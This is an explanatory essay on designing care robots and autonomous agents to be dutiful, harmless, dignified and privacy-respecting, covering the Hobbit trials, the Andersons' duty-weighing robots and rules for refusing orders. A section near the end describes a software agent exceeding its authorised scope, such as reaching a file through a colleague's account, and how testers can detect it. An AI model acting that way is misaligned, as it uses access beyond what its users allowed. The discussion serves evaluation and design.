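# Dutifulness, Absence of Harm, Dignity and Privacy as Design Properties of Robots and Autonomous Agents

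## What does it mean to design a robot to be dutiful, harmless and respectful?

A service robot does useful tasks for people, such as care, cleaning or delivery, outside industrial production. Many of these robots work in homes and care facilities, close to people who may be old, ill or alone. In these settings, a robot should not only function without injuring anyone but also keep to its task and report when it cannot do it. It should avoid frightening or distressing the people around it, treat them with dignity and respect their privacy.

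*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a prototype from the research project ALMI. The wheeled robot has an arm and supports a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It brings the ingredients for a pasta dish and reminds the user of each cooking step. If it detects the user lying on the floor, it can call emergency support. The project worked out these tasks with prospective users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

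Suppose a robot like this one works in the flat of an older woman who lives alone. It can fail her in at least four ways, and other machines have already failed people in three of them.

A dutiful robot reliably does its task within the authority it has, and says so when it cannot. A robot that is asked for someone's glasses, misses them and returns to its dock without reporting that the search failed is not dutiful. Vincze and Bajones report a similar problem in *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, which describes 371 days of trials with a robot helper called Hobbit in 18 homes of older people. Users accepted Hobbit's navigation, which worked 98% of the time, but not its object detection, which failed about half the time. They could forgive a single failure as long as the robot reported it, and most were willing to help it.

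The second failure also comes from Hobbit. In one home the robot drove out of its docking station for no apparent reason and without explanation. When it did so again, the user no longer felt safe and became the only person in the study to end the trial. The harm was psychological, and Vincze and Bajones mention no injury. Psychological harm includes any damage to a person's mental state or health, from passing fear and stress to dependence or illness.

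Next, the woman, who is undressed, asks the robot to open the curtains. The robot obeys and exposes her to people in the street. Dignity means the equal worth of every person and the treatment each person is owed because of it. A human carer who understood this would have stopped before opening the curtains.

In the last failure, the camera that the robot uses to detect falls also films her in the bathroom. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner filmed a person using the bathroom and people at the robot company spread the footage on social media.

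### Robots, agents and what one can check

In its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks "for humans or equipment", in personal or professional use. A robot in ISO's sense also needs some autonomy, which is the ability to perform its tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Autonomy is a matter of degree. The International Federation of Robotics' *service robots* describes a range from machines that share the work with a person to machines that need no active intervention.

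"Autonomous agent" is a wider term than "robot", covering any robot or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier, 2012) applies the term to both software and robots, with examples from electronic commerce to companion robots. A program that books appointments can be an autonomous agent, but it is not a robot, because ISO reserves that word for physical mechanisms that move.

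A design property is a feature that designers want a system to have and describe precisely enough for someone to check whether the system has it. To call dutifulness or dignity a design property is also to claim that it can be described and checked in this way. Hobbit's 98% in navigation easily meets this standard, but "treats its user with dignity" does not, at least not yet.

Dignity is the hardest of the four in this respect. *Dignity*, a chapter on the ethics of AI, notes that the concept is prominent in human rights instruments, especially constitutions, and that some critics call it useless in ethical debates. Engineers have a similar practical complaint, since nobody can test a robot for dignity until somebody has said which behaviour would violate it. It helps to distinguish three levels of description, which people who discuss robot ethics often switch between without saying so.

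A value, such as dignity, names what matters. A requirement states what a particular system must or must not do for the sake of that value, in words that a person can check against the robot's behaviour: do not expose an undressed user. A rule connects the requirement to things that the machine can detect and do. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) works with such a rule for a healthcare robot. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells the user why. A further exception applies if the user is highly distressed, and then the robot opens them after all. Written in the order in which a program would run it, the rule becomes:

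- if the user is dressed, open the curtains;
- otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed;
- otherwise, open them.

A program can execute the curtain rule, which is an improvement on the word "dignity". But the rule covers much less than the requirement does. It has no clause for a user who undresses after the curtains are open, or for a visitor at the front door, so a robot could follow it perfectly and still expose her. The robot also has to classify her as dressed or undressed, which in practice probably means pointing a sensor at her, so the rule creates a privacy problem of its own.

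Calinescu and colleagues build this dependence into their design process. They ask designers to list a robot's capabilities before anyone writes rules, because a capability such as a camera determines which norms are relevant. Designers return to the list whenever a rule requires a capability the robot lacks, or when a capability proves objectionable. If no combination of capabilities and rules is coherent, Calinescu and colleagues consider halting the project a valid outcome.

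They also add a link between value and rule called a proxy, which is an actionable stand-in for an abstract principle. For the ALMI robot, the principle is human autonomy, a person's freedom to run her own life. The proxy is her assent, and the matching capability is using voice recognition to check whether she assents to a call for help. Under the resulting rule, the robot must call emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless she does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time.

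Respect for autonomy was the right value to start from, but assent is a flawed proxy for it. A woman who has slipped, feels fine and wants no ambulance does not assent, but neither does a woman who is unconscious. Read literally, the rule blocks the call in both cases and could leave the unconscious woman without help. The outcome then depends on how the software fills in "assents" when nobody answers. An automated check by Calinescu and colleagues flagged their sample rules as too restrictive for the robot's own purpose.

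### Why a body matters

Most of this could apply to a phone app. Robots add physical force, which engineers have dealt with for decades, and some less obvious difficulties.

People respond to a machine that moves by itself, apparently towards a goal, as if it were almost a social being. Araiza-Illan and colleagues call such machines "quasi-social actors" and connect this response with a tendency to explain the machine's behaviour by intentions. This helps explain the Hobbit user's reaction, since a robot that drives out of its corner unprompted seems to want something in a way that a laptop waking up unprompted does not. Designers can strengthen the effect by giving a robot a human look and manner, but users may not be asking for this. In workshops with more than 100 older adults in Sweden and Austria, Vincze and Bajones found that people were content for a robot to look like a clever piece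 of technology and did not ask for a humanoid.

A robot is also harder to stop using than an app, which one can simply uninstall, because it stays in the room and affects the space even when switched off. For some users, losing the robot's help is the bigger problem. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues point out in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that when a robot physically assists a person with an impairment, ending the service can determine whether that person manages daily activities independently. The argument that an unhappy user can always turn the robot off is therefore weak in the homes where assistive robots are most useful.

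A robot shares space with people, so it can intrude on their privacy just by being in the bedroom with something on its front that looks like a face. A web service intrudes mainly through the data it gathers. Araiza-Illan and colleagues concede that smartphones, smart televisions and other connected devices raise similar problems, but they think robots make them worse, because a robot can collect data more actively and its presence alone can disturb the experience of being in private.

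### From Asimov's laws to the Dagstuhl roadmap

The best-known attempt to write good behaviour into robots is the three laws in a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the other two. The laws cover absence of harm and a crude form of dutifulness, and rank the first above the second. They leave out dignity and privacy, and the robot at the curtains would have broken none of them unless embarrassment counts as harm.

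*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) explains why real designers cannot use Asimov's laws. No robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm, or understand every order when even people get confused about what instructions mean. Asimov's own plots depend on loopholes in the laws. The paper's main objection, though, is that robots are tools, so any law must apply to the people who design, sell and use them.

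The group behind the *Principles* had met in September 2010 at a retreat held by two UK research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities. It published its text online in 2011, and the British standard BS 8611 later incorporated it. The text sets five rules for people:

1. Do not design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
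2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, so design them to be safe and secure.
4. Do not design robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and let their machine nature show.
5. Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group illustrated the second rule with an example very close to the flat with the curtains. A care robot might usefully monitor a vulnerable person around the clock and send the data to a hospital. Designers have to weigh that benefit against the person's right to privacy and to control her own life, which includes refusing treatment. The group suggested keeping data only for a limited time and providing off-switches. It found the fourth rule the most difficult to express. A toy that gives comfort is welcome,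 but once its owner is attached to it, a manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge the owner to meet them.

If Boden and colleagues are right about responsibility, "dutiful" describes the behaviour people should build into a robot, and whether a machine could have duties of its own is a separate dispute.

Researchers took up the wider question again in September 2023, at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar report by Fisher and colleagues came first, and the roadmap by Araiza-Illan and colleagues followed as a journal article in December 2025. The roadmap suggests four rights that a responsibly designed robot should respect:

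- **Dignity:** the inherent worth of every member of society whom a robot may affect.
- **Autonomy:** people's ability to act on their own interests and aspirations, individually and together.
- **Privacy:** people's need to protect sensitive information about themselves and to share it only with those they choose.
- **Safety:** no exposure to robots that pose serious threats to life, health or well-being.

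The list also includes trust, justice, accountability and sustainability, which imply that robots should be transparent, understandable and predictable. The participants chose the values through rounds of voting and did not rank them. They describe themselves as mostly researchers from the Global North and say they left out legal questions, so the list reflects what one well-informed group could agree on.

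Some of its wording matters a great deal for a robot in a home. The 2023 report counts "physical and emotional well-being" as part of safety, which clearly covers the frightened Hobbit user. The 2025 definition refers to "serious threats", and it is debatable whether two unexplained trips out of a docking station amount to one. The definition of privacy covers only information, although the same article later treats a robot's mere presence as a possible violation. *RobotValues* (2026), which evaluates household robots in situations where human values conflict, closes this gap by defining privacy to include users' and bystanders' control over private space as well as information.

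### Four demands without a common list

No standard lists dutifulness, absence of harm, dignity and privacy together, and several papers treat one as part of another. *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots* (Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, 2018) counts privacy, autonomy, freedom from pain and a sense of identity as matters of dignity. *Good Things Come in Trees* (2024) draws on Riek and Howard's 2014 code of ethics for people who work on human-robot interaction, which puts both emotional needs and the right to privacy under "human dignity". *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, groups psychological harm with physical injury and calls for respect and dignity together.

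The curtain case belongs under both dignity and privacy, but the two are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Drawing the curtains stops the neighbours from seeing a woman undressed, which deleting footage can't do, but it leaves any video of her on a company's server.

Of the four properties, dutifulness has the least settled name. It is not one of the Dagstuhl values, though its parts appear separately among them. Araiza-Illan and colleagues treat reliability, meaning that a robot will "do its job", as part of trust. *Humanoid Factors* calls reliability an ethical obligation because erratic behaviour burdens people even when it hurts nobody. At the seminar, the computer scientist Michael Fisher argued that reliability is not enough once a robot makes its own decisions, because people then also need reason to believe that it decides for their benefit, which he called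 "beneficiality". Other researchers write about honouring commitments, or about staying within authorised scope, meaning the actions, places, data and systems that an agent has permission to use for its task.

The duty to report failure is called introspection, and the roadmap supports it with a small calculation comparing two systems that locate a vehicle. The first is right 99% of the time but never detects its own errors, so the vehicle relies on a wrong position without warning 1% of the time. The second is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors, so the vehicle relies on a wrong position without warning only 0.1% of the time (1% of 10%). However, the second system has to stop or ask for help about one time in ten, which may be awkward for a car at speed. The Hobbit users might well have preferred the second system, since they were mostly willing to help a robot that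 reported being stuck.

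## When is a machine dutiful to its purpose?

A machine is dutiful if it does its assigned task, keeps its commitments over time, stays within its authorised scope and reports its failures. A robot that reminds people to take their medicine could easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulated dilemma for a robot that reminds a resident to take his medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medicine. The robot has finished if its task was only to deliver a reminder. But if its task was to help him keep to his treatment, it could still remind him again or report to an off-site care worker. The robot's designer has to choose between these two tasks.

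The snooze also commits the robot to coming back later, even if another resident has since asked for a drink and the robot's battery is running down, so it cannot simply act on the latest instruction. Scope limits how it may pursue the task. Hiding tablets in residents' food might get them to take more of their medicine, but nobody gave the robot permission to do that. If the resident never takes the medicine, the robot should tell someone who can act on it, provided it has permission to tell that person.

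Dutifulness differs from obedience, which means doing what the person in front of the robot says. A dutiful robot reminds the resident to take his tablets at ten o'clock without needing a new order, and it does not give them to a visitor who orders it to.

Dutifulness requires more than reliability, since a robot could deliver the wrong tablets punctually every morning. Michael Fisher's beneficiality, the requirement that a robot decide for people's benefit, adds part of what is missing. Judging whether a robot meets this requirement involves knowing why it chooses an action as well as what it does. *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019) therefore proposes building the software in two layers. Ordinary feedback control handles movement, much as an autopilot keeps an aircraft level. A separate program with explicit beliefs and intentions makes the decisions that a pilot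 would make. Engineers can then check a requirement against every path that the decision program can take. The method works only if somebody has written the intentions down, and Fisher warns that adaptive behaviour can be hard or impossible to understand from the code alone.

Good intentions don't make a robot dutiful either. If a resident looks tired and a robot cancels her dinner with a friend, it may be trying to help her, but she never gave it authority over her diary.

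### Can a machine have duties at all?

Having a duty seems to require the ability to tell right from wrong, and it is doubtful that a robot has it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes the debate over whether an artificial agent can be a moral agent as far from settled. It also points out that a person can have her own motive to behave ethically, whereas a machine's motive comes from its designers, users and regulators. If so, calling a robot "dutiful" seems to be a figure of speech.

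*Demands of Dignity in Robotic Care* (Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen, 2019) draws a useful distinction between norms about what someone ought to do, which apply only to moral agents, and norms about how something ought to be, which apply to any artefact. A clock ought to show the time reliably and a chair ought not to collapse under a person's weight, although neither has any duties. The duties fall on people: clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, sellers should warn customers about unreliable ones, and people who arrange to meet should warn each other if their clocks are unreliable.

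Laitinen and colleagues developed this distinction for dignity in elderly care, but it applies equally well to dutifulness. An engineer can test the requirement "This robot ought to return after a snooze," and the robot can meet it without a conscience.

When something goes wrong and the robot is not a moral agent, Laitinen and colleagues expect manufacturers, sellers, owners, trainers, users, legislators and even the voters who elected them to share the responsibility in different ways. They call this a practical challenge, which understates the problem, because when so many people share a responsibility, each can easily leave it to the others.

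The comparison with clocks is also limited because a clock has one job, while a care robot has several that can conflict. People have to decide how the robot ought to behave when it can't do them all.

### Ross's duties and the Andersons' robot

In an influential 1930 account of such conflicts, the philosopher W. D. Ross argued that a person has several duties at once. Each is *prima facie* (Latin for "at first sight"), meaning that it binds her unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* gives the example of a trivial promise, which one should generally keep, but not if breaking it would prevent much harm. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) contrasts Ross's approach with act utilitarianism, which makes an action right only if it produces the greatest net pleasure for those affected. Ross thought that any theory based on a single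 principle was bound to fail.

The weighing is the difficult part, and defenders of the approach have given programmers little help with it. Anderson and Anderson note in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* that these defenders have offered no principle for the weighing and have maintained that the right answer is intuitively obvious in particular cases.

One solution, described by Charisi and colleagues, is to give the system a complete, fixed ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and have it pick the action that violates the ranking least. Engineers can verify such a ranking fairly easily, but it is crude. If avoiding harm always comes first, the system could let a house be destroyed to spare someone a scratch.

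Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, chose a different solution. Their software learns how to weigh duties from cases that ethicists have already decided. With the roboticist Vincent Berenz they applied it to Nao, a humanoid robot, in the care of older people. As Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, set it out, the robot works with three lists:

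- **Ten perceptions:** low battery, fully charged, time for a medication reminder, reminded, refused medication, persistent immobility, engaged, no interaction, warned, ignored warning.
- **Seven duties:** honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy, prevent immobility.
- **Six actions:** charge, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify an overseer, seek a task.

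At each decision, the software turns the robot's current perceptions into a table called the action matrix, which scores every action on every duty. A positive score means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means it violates the duty. The software then uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs and rank them, and the robot performs the highest-ranked action.

Anderson and colleagues give one completed matrix, evidently for a moment when a reminder is due. Minimising harm, minimising non-interaction and preventing immobility score zero for every action, which leaves four duties that make a difference:

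| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. Charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1, so adding up the scores would not have settled the choice. The learned principle breaks the tie in favour of the commitment. Reminding also scores no better than charging on doing good to the patient, so in this matrix the robot reminds him because a reminder is due, not because the medicine will benefit him. This is about as close as the literature comes to representing dutifulness numerically.

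### How the robot learns to rank actions

Anderson and Anderson (2014) explain the learning program, GenEth, with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist decides that the car should not take control. The two options are equal on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, but not taking control is two degrees better on respect for the driver's autonomy. GenEth records the case as the difference between the options, (0, 0, 2), and adds the negative, (0, 0, −2), as an example of a wrong choice.

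The program starts with a principle general enough to permit every choice. It then raises the minimum score for each duty until the principle rules out the wrong choice but still permits the right one. After one case, the principle is that an action is preferable if it is at most one degree worse on autonomy.

In the second case the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Taking over is two degrees better on staying in lane but two degrees worse on autonomy, so the first principle would forbid it. GenEth therefore adds an alternative clause that makes an action preferable if it is at least one degree better on staying in lane. It also tightens the original clause, which would otherwise accept the wrong choice in the new case.

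If an ethicist judges two cases differently although their numbers are identical, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist then has to name a missing relevant feature or use a finer scale. Because every clause comes from particular cases, the robot can cite those cases to justify what it does.

### A patient who refuses his medicine

For medication reminders, Anderson and Anderson used three duties: minimising harm, maximising benefit and respecting autonomy. Harm and autonomy run from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. GenEth learned that notifying an overseer is preferable to not notifying one if at least one of these clauses holds:

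1. Notifying is at least 1 degree better on harm.
2. Notifying is at least 3 degrees better on benefit.
3. Notifying is no more than 1 degree worse on harm, no more than 3 degrees worse on benefit and no more than 1 degree worse on autonomy.

In their worked example, a patient refuses medicine that he needs to avoid harm. Notifying the overseer scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and +1. The differences are 1 − (−1) = 2 on harm and −1 − 1 = −2 on autonomy. The first clause holds, so the robot notifies the overseer even though this overrides the patient's wishes.

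The outcome changes if the medicine matters less. The values here are illustrative. Suppose the tablet only eases some stiffness, so refusing it does no harm. Notifying scores 0 on harm, +1 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, while not notifying scores 0, −1 and +1. The differences are 0, 2 and −2. The first clause fails because 0 is less than 1, the second fails because 2 is less than 3, and the third fails on autonomy, so the robot accepts the refusal. If refusing meant losing the whole benefit, not notifying would score −2 on benefit and the difference would rise to 3. The second clause would then hold, so the robot would notify the overseer.

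A robot's response to a refusal of medicine can change over time. According to Scientific American, the overseer, typically a physician, tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The overseer also enters the greatest expected benefit and how long it would take to lose it. The robot recalculates the scores as the hours pass, so it can accept a refusal at ten o'clock and email the overseer later.

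Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot called ETHEL reminding a resident to take his medicine. He is busy talking and says he will take it later, and ETHEL accepts that. A doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so ETHEL reminds him again, explains why it cannot accept another delay and, when he still ignores it, finds a nurse.

This is a sensible way to treat a competent adult, but it relies heavily on the physician's estimates. The robot cannot independently check that the tablet is worth +2 rather than +1, and in the stiffness example a difference of one degree determines whether the nurse hears about the refusal.

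The learned principle also has a flaw that can be found by hand. If notifying is 1 degree worse than the alternative on harm, 3 degrees worse on benefit and 1 degree worse on autonomy, it satisfies the third clause, so the principle ranks it higher even though it is worse on every duty. The reverse comparison satisfies the first clause, so the principle also ranks the alternative higher, and the robot has no usable ranking of the two. GenEth keeps a principle as general as its training cases allow, and evidently nobody had entered a case like this one.

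The Andersons test such principles by comparing a machine's choices with those of ethicists. They put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. But one of the five had worked on the project, and about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so the figure is probably inflated.

The method also needs ethicists to agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect them to, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think machines should not decide on their own. That is a serious restriction for a home robot, which can hardly withdraw whenever a question becomes controversial.

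### When should a robot refuse an order?

A robot that weighs duties will sometimes have to turn down a direct order. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a directive:

1. **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** it can do it now, given its other goals.
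4. **Social role and obligation:** its relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. **Normative permissibility:** doing it violates no normative principle.

Most robots that rejected orders at the time could only plead ignorance or inability, which belong to the first two conditions. The last two matter most for dutifulness, and Briggs and Scheutz combine them in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

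A robot α adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission not to do it. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can order ordinary things, but only an administrator can order certain goals. The robot has permission not to do anything that could possibly harm an agent, including itself. Taken literally, this would let it refuse to carry hot tea, so further rules have to state which actions count as harmful in which situations.

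Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao robot at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, the robot accepted the goal, but its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused. When the person repeated the order, the robot's beliefs already included the lack of support, so it never adopted the goal and objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and the robot walked when ordered again.

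The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions, and some flexibility is surely necessary. But the robot took the person's word. That may be acceptable when only the robot can fall, but it would be dangerous if a visitor could obtain a resident's tablets by saying that her doctor had approved it. A natural repair would be to apply the role rules to exceptions as well, so that only someone with the right authority can set a safety rule aside. In another demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot already rejects an order because the speaker lacks the appropriate relationship to it. All of these demonstrations are proofs of concept, and the researchers left systematic tests with people for later.

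How a robot refuses also matters. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, treat this as a separate challenge from deciding when to refuse. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a care home where a resident called Mohammed asks a robot to fetch a bag with his cigarettes in it. The robot should first find out through conversation that he wants to smoke and try to resolve the conflict. It should resort to "intelligent disobedience" only if that fails, and refuse with an explanation suited to him and his mental condition. One proposed measure of success is how often the robot resolves a conflict without disobeying.

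This is a better procedure than a flat no, but it does not show that the robot should refuse at all. Plenty of adults smoke, and a human carer might bring the bag and walk Mohammed to the garden. Whether the robot should refuse depends on the rules of the home, his condition and who is entitled to limit what he does.

### Whose purpose counts?

The same problem arises when a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, see a conflict between respect for his autonomy and the duty to prevent harm. In their example, his doctor has told the robot to contact her if he starts to drink heavily, because heavy drinking could mean he is becoming depressed or could interact dangerously with his medication. They conclude that the robot should contact her and not pour the wine.

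That may well be right if the patient agreed to the arrangement when he was sober. If he did not, the robot is informing on him in his own home, and he would object to it serving the doctor. The example does not mention whether he agreed, which seems to matter more than the number of glasses.

The duty to honour commitments leaves the same gap. With the medication robot, the physician enters the reminder time and the patient receives the reminder. The robot keeps a commitment that they may understand quite differently, and the score of +1 doesn't record to whom the robot owes the reminder.

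Manufacturers have purposes too, such as selling subscriptions or keeping users engaged. None of the seven duties in the Andersons' robot is owed to its maker, but a commercial robot will probably serve its maker's purposes as well. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that AI assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They want the governing principles to come from fair deliberation in society, including laws and ethical standards. This rules out serving only the developer or only the user, but it does not settle what a robot should do in a specific case, such as the one involving the wine.

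Companies can at least state their purposes openly. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, 2026) examines a document in which Intuition Robotics, a maker of companion robots for older people who live alone, sets out ethical guidance for its developers and commitments to the public. Outsiders can hold a company to a text like this. The analysis is not independent, because two of the paper's authors wrote or contributed to the documents it studies.

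A reasonable minimum would be to decide who may give the robot which instructions and to tell the user before it arrives. In Laitinen's example, a clock seller has to warn customers that a clock is unreliable. By the same logic, the supplier of a care robot should warn the patient that it reports to his doctor.

### Software agents that exceed their scope

A care robot's body limits what it can do. It cannot open a locked cabinet without a key or be in two rooms at once. A software agent, however, may have access to far more than its task requires. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight may have left it logged in to her email, calendar and bank, even though she has only given it permission to make the booking.

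Gabriel and colleagues define advanced AI assistants as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Users give these agents high-level instructions and leave most limits unstated, as people do with each other. The potential for accidents from poorly specified or misinterpreted instructions grows with the agent's autonomy.

Testers should measure whether an agent stays in scope separately from whether it completes its task, because it can exceed its scope and still complete the task. It may even complete the task more often that way, if the quickest way to get a file is through a colleague's account. A test that records only whether the agent found the file would count that as a success. To detect the breach, testers have to list beforehand the accounts, data and systems the agent may use, then check its actions against the list. They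 should also include tasks that the agent cannot complete within its permissions. On these tasks, a dutiful agent stops and reports that it needs more access.

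## How can a robot cause fear or stress without injuring anyone?

A robot that does its task and stays within its authorised scope can still harm people. Designers therefore also want it to "do no harm", which medical ethics calls the principle of nonmaleficence. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) apply this principle to healthcare robots and argue that designers have to make several difficult decisions before they can program robots to follow it.

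Hutler and colleagues base the principle on the duties of the nurse or doctor who works with the robot. A nurse may give a robot a task only if she reasonably believes it will not violate the obligations she would have if she did the task herself. Otherwise she could escape her duties by delegating them. Avoiding harm is the minimum that medical ethics demands of her, so it is also the minimum for the robot. They allow that this requirement may not apply where little harm is possible, as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into someone's toe.

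### Which harms is a robot responsible for?

Nonmaleficence is narrower than Asimov's first law because it mainly forbids causing harm, not failing to prevent it. The distinction can be unclear, however. A surgical robot that leaves a sponge inside a patient has only failed to act, but Hutler and colleagues say it caused the resulting infection because removing the sponge was part of its task.

Designers therefore have to define what the paper calls a sphere of responsibility, which depends on the robot's task and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs isn't responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can detect the fall. The risky choices of a competent adult may lie outside the sphere. "Responsible" here means that the robot has to take a harm into account, not that it is to blame for it.

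The robot also needs a catalogue of possible harms, or "harm ontology". One being developed is a network that links objects, their attributes and the vulnerabilities of people nearby. Computer vision identifies the objects and people in a scene, and the network then infers who is in danger from what. The danger depends on how the objects and people are related. A floor-cleaning robot does no harm if it knocks against a shopping trolley, but it may cause a serious injury if it knocks away an old person's cane. The catalogue is meant to include psychological, financial, reputational and cultural harms as well as physical ones.

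Finally, the robot has to work out which possible harms it should avoid, which Hutler and colleagues call moral-scene assessment. A surgical robot must accept the incision as part of the operation and still avoid nicking an artery. The paper offers no test results for any of this. Hutler and colleagues also warn against copying human ethics too closely. They generally support the Andersons' method of training on cases, but they worry that cases written for human carers could teach a robot the wrong lesson, such as challenging a patient's decision because the decision does not seem fully autonomous.

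An incident in Macau in March 2026 shows how difficult it would be to include fear in such a catalogue. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) reports that a woman looking at her phone suddenly noticed a humanoid robot behind her. It had not touched her and she was not injured, but she felt unwell and needed hospital treatment. In The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026), the operator said that the robot had simply waited behind her on a narrow pavement and that its lights may have startled her when she turned round.

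If he is right, the robot did what a polite pedestrian would have done. The hazard was that it stood close to an elderly woman, out of sight, and she did not know it was there. A catalogue of relations could include this hazard, which a catalogue of dangerous objects would miss, but the robot would still have to detect that she hadn't noticed it.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

Engineers have better-established ways to limit physical harm than to limit fear or stress. Haratian (2024) describes two for industrial robots that share space with workers. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away a worker is, and the robot slows down as the worker approaches. Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot can push.

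The forces permitted for humanoids can be small. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes control software that lets a humanoid's upper body yield when it hugs someone or helps them stand up. Its force threshold can be set between 5 and 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms. Another method in the survey widens a robot arm's safety margin when the software is less certain where a person's hand will go, which cut intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold. Neither study measured how safe people felt.

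The Macau robot would probably have met any such limit, since it exerted no force and, on the operator's account, was standing still.

### What frightens people about a robot?

Speed and closeness are the best-documented causes of this fear or stress. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reviews earlier findings that pedestrians want more room when a robot passes faster and feel less comfortable as the sideways gap shrinks. In encounters with e-scooters, people's comfort also depended on the projected time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the person and the scooter would meet if neither changed course. A robot heading towards a standing person from two metres away would reach them in ten seconds at 0.2 metres per second, but in two seconds at 1 metre per second.

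*Role of Reference Frames for a Safe Human–Robot Interaction* notes, in discussing earlier research, that comfort also depends on whether people can see the robot move. A robot that approaches from behind gives people no warning or time to step aside. This is a problem for a home robot that follows its user from room to room, because it is often behind the user.

Sudden movements can alarm people even when the robot is moving out of their way. In *Look Further* (2026), ten people each met a delivery robot in a corridor while a hidden operator controlled it. They liked it best when the robot moved to the side, but felt less safe when it swerved abruptly at 2 or 4 metres. Six metres was still uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres some people found the manoeuvre confusing, presumably because they couldn't tell that the robot was making way for them. The researchers settled on 8 metres.

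Unexplained movement can also cause stress. *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues, 2021) attributes workers' anxiety to robots that change course and approach without giving any information about their plans. Making the plan clear doesn't always help. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* reports an experiment in which a robot moved in a way that made its goal easier to read. People worked out the goal in 33% less time but felt no safer.

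A robot can frighten people by its appearance alone. *SensHRPS* (2025) connects highly humanlike robots with the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite human, and suggests that a tall humanoid may need to keep a greater distance. In November 2026, a hospital in Nanjing removed a humanoid guide within a day after complaints that it scared patients and visitors, a Korean newspaper reported (최, 2026, *마주친 사람마다 기겁…中 병원에 설치된 인간형 로봇, 하루 만에 철거*). The robot had long black hair, white medical clothing and an odd posture, and one visitor wrote online that it had nearly made her faint (서, 2026, *귀신인 줄 알고 기절할 뻔”…中 병원 고객 푹 숙인 '긴 생머리 여성'*).

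A robot's posture is easier to change than its whole design. *Humanoid Factors* recommends a neck that turns independently, so that a robot can glance at someone without turning its torso towards them.

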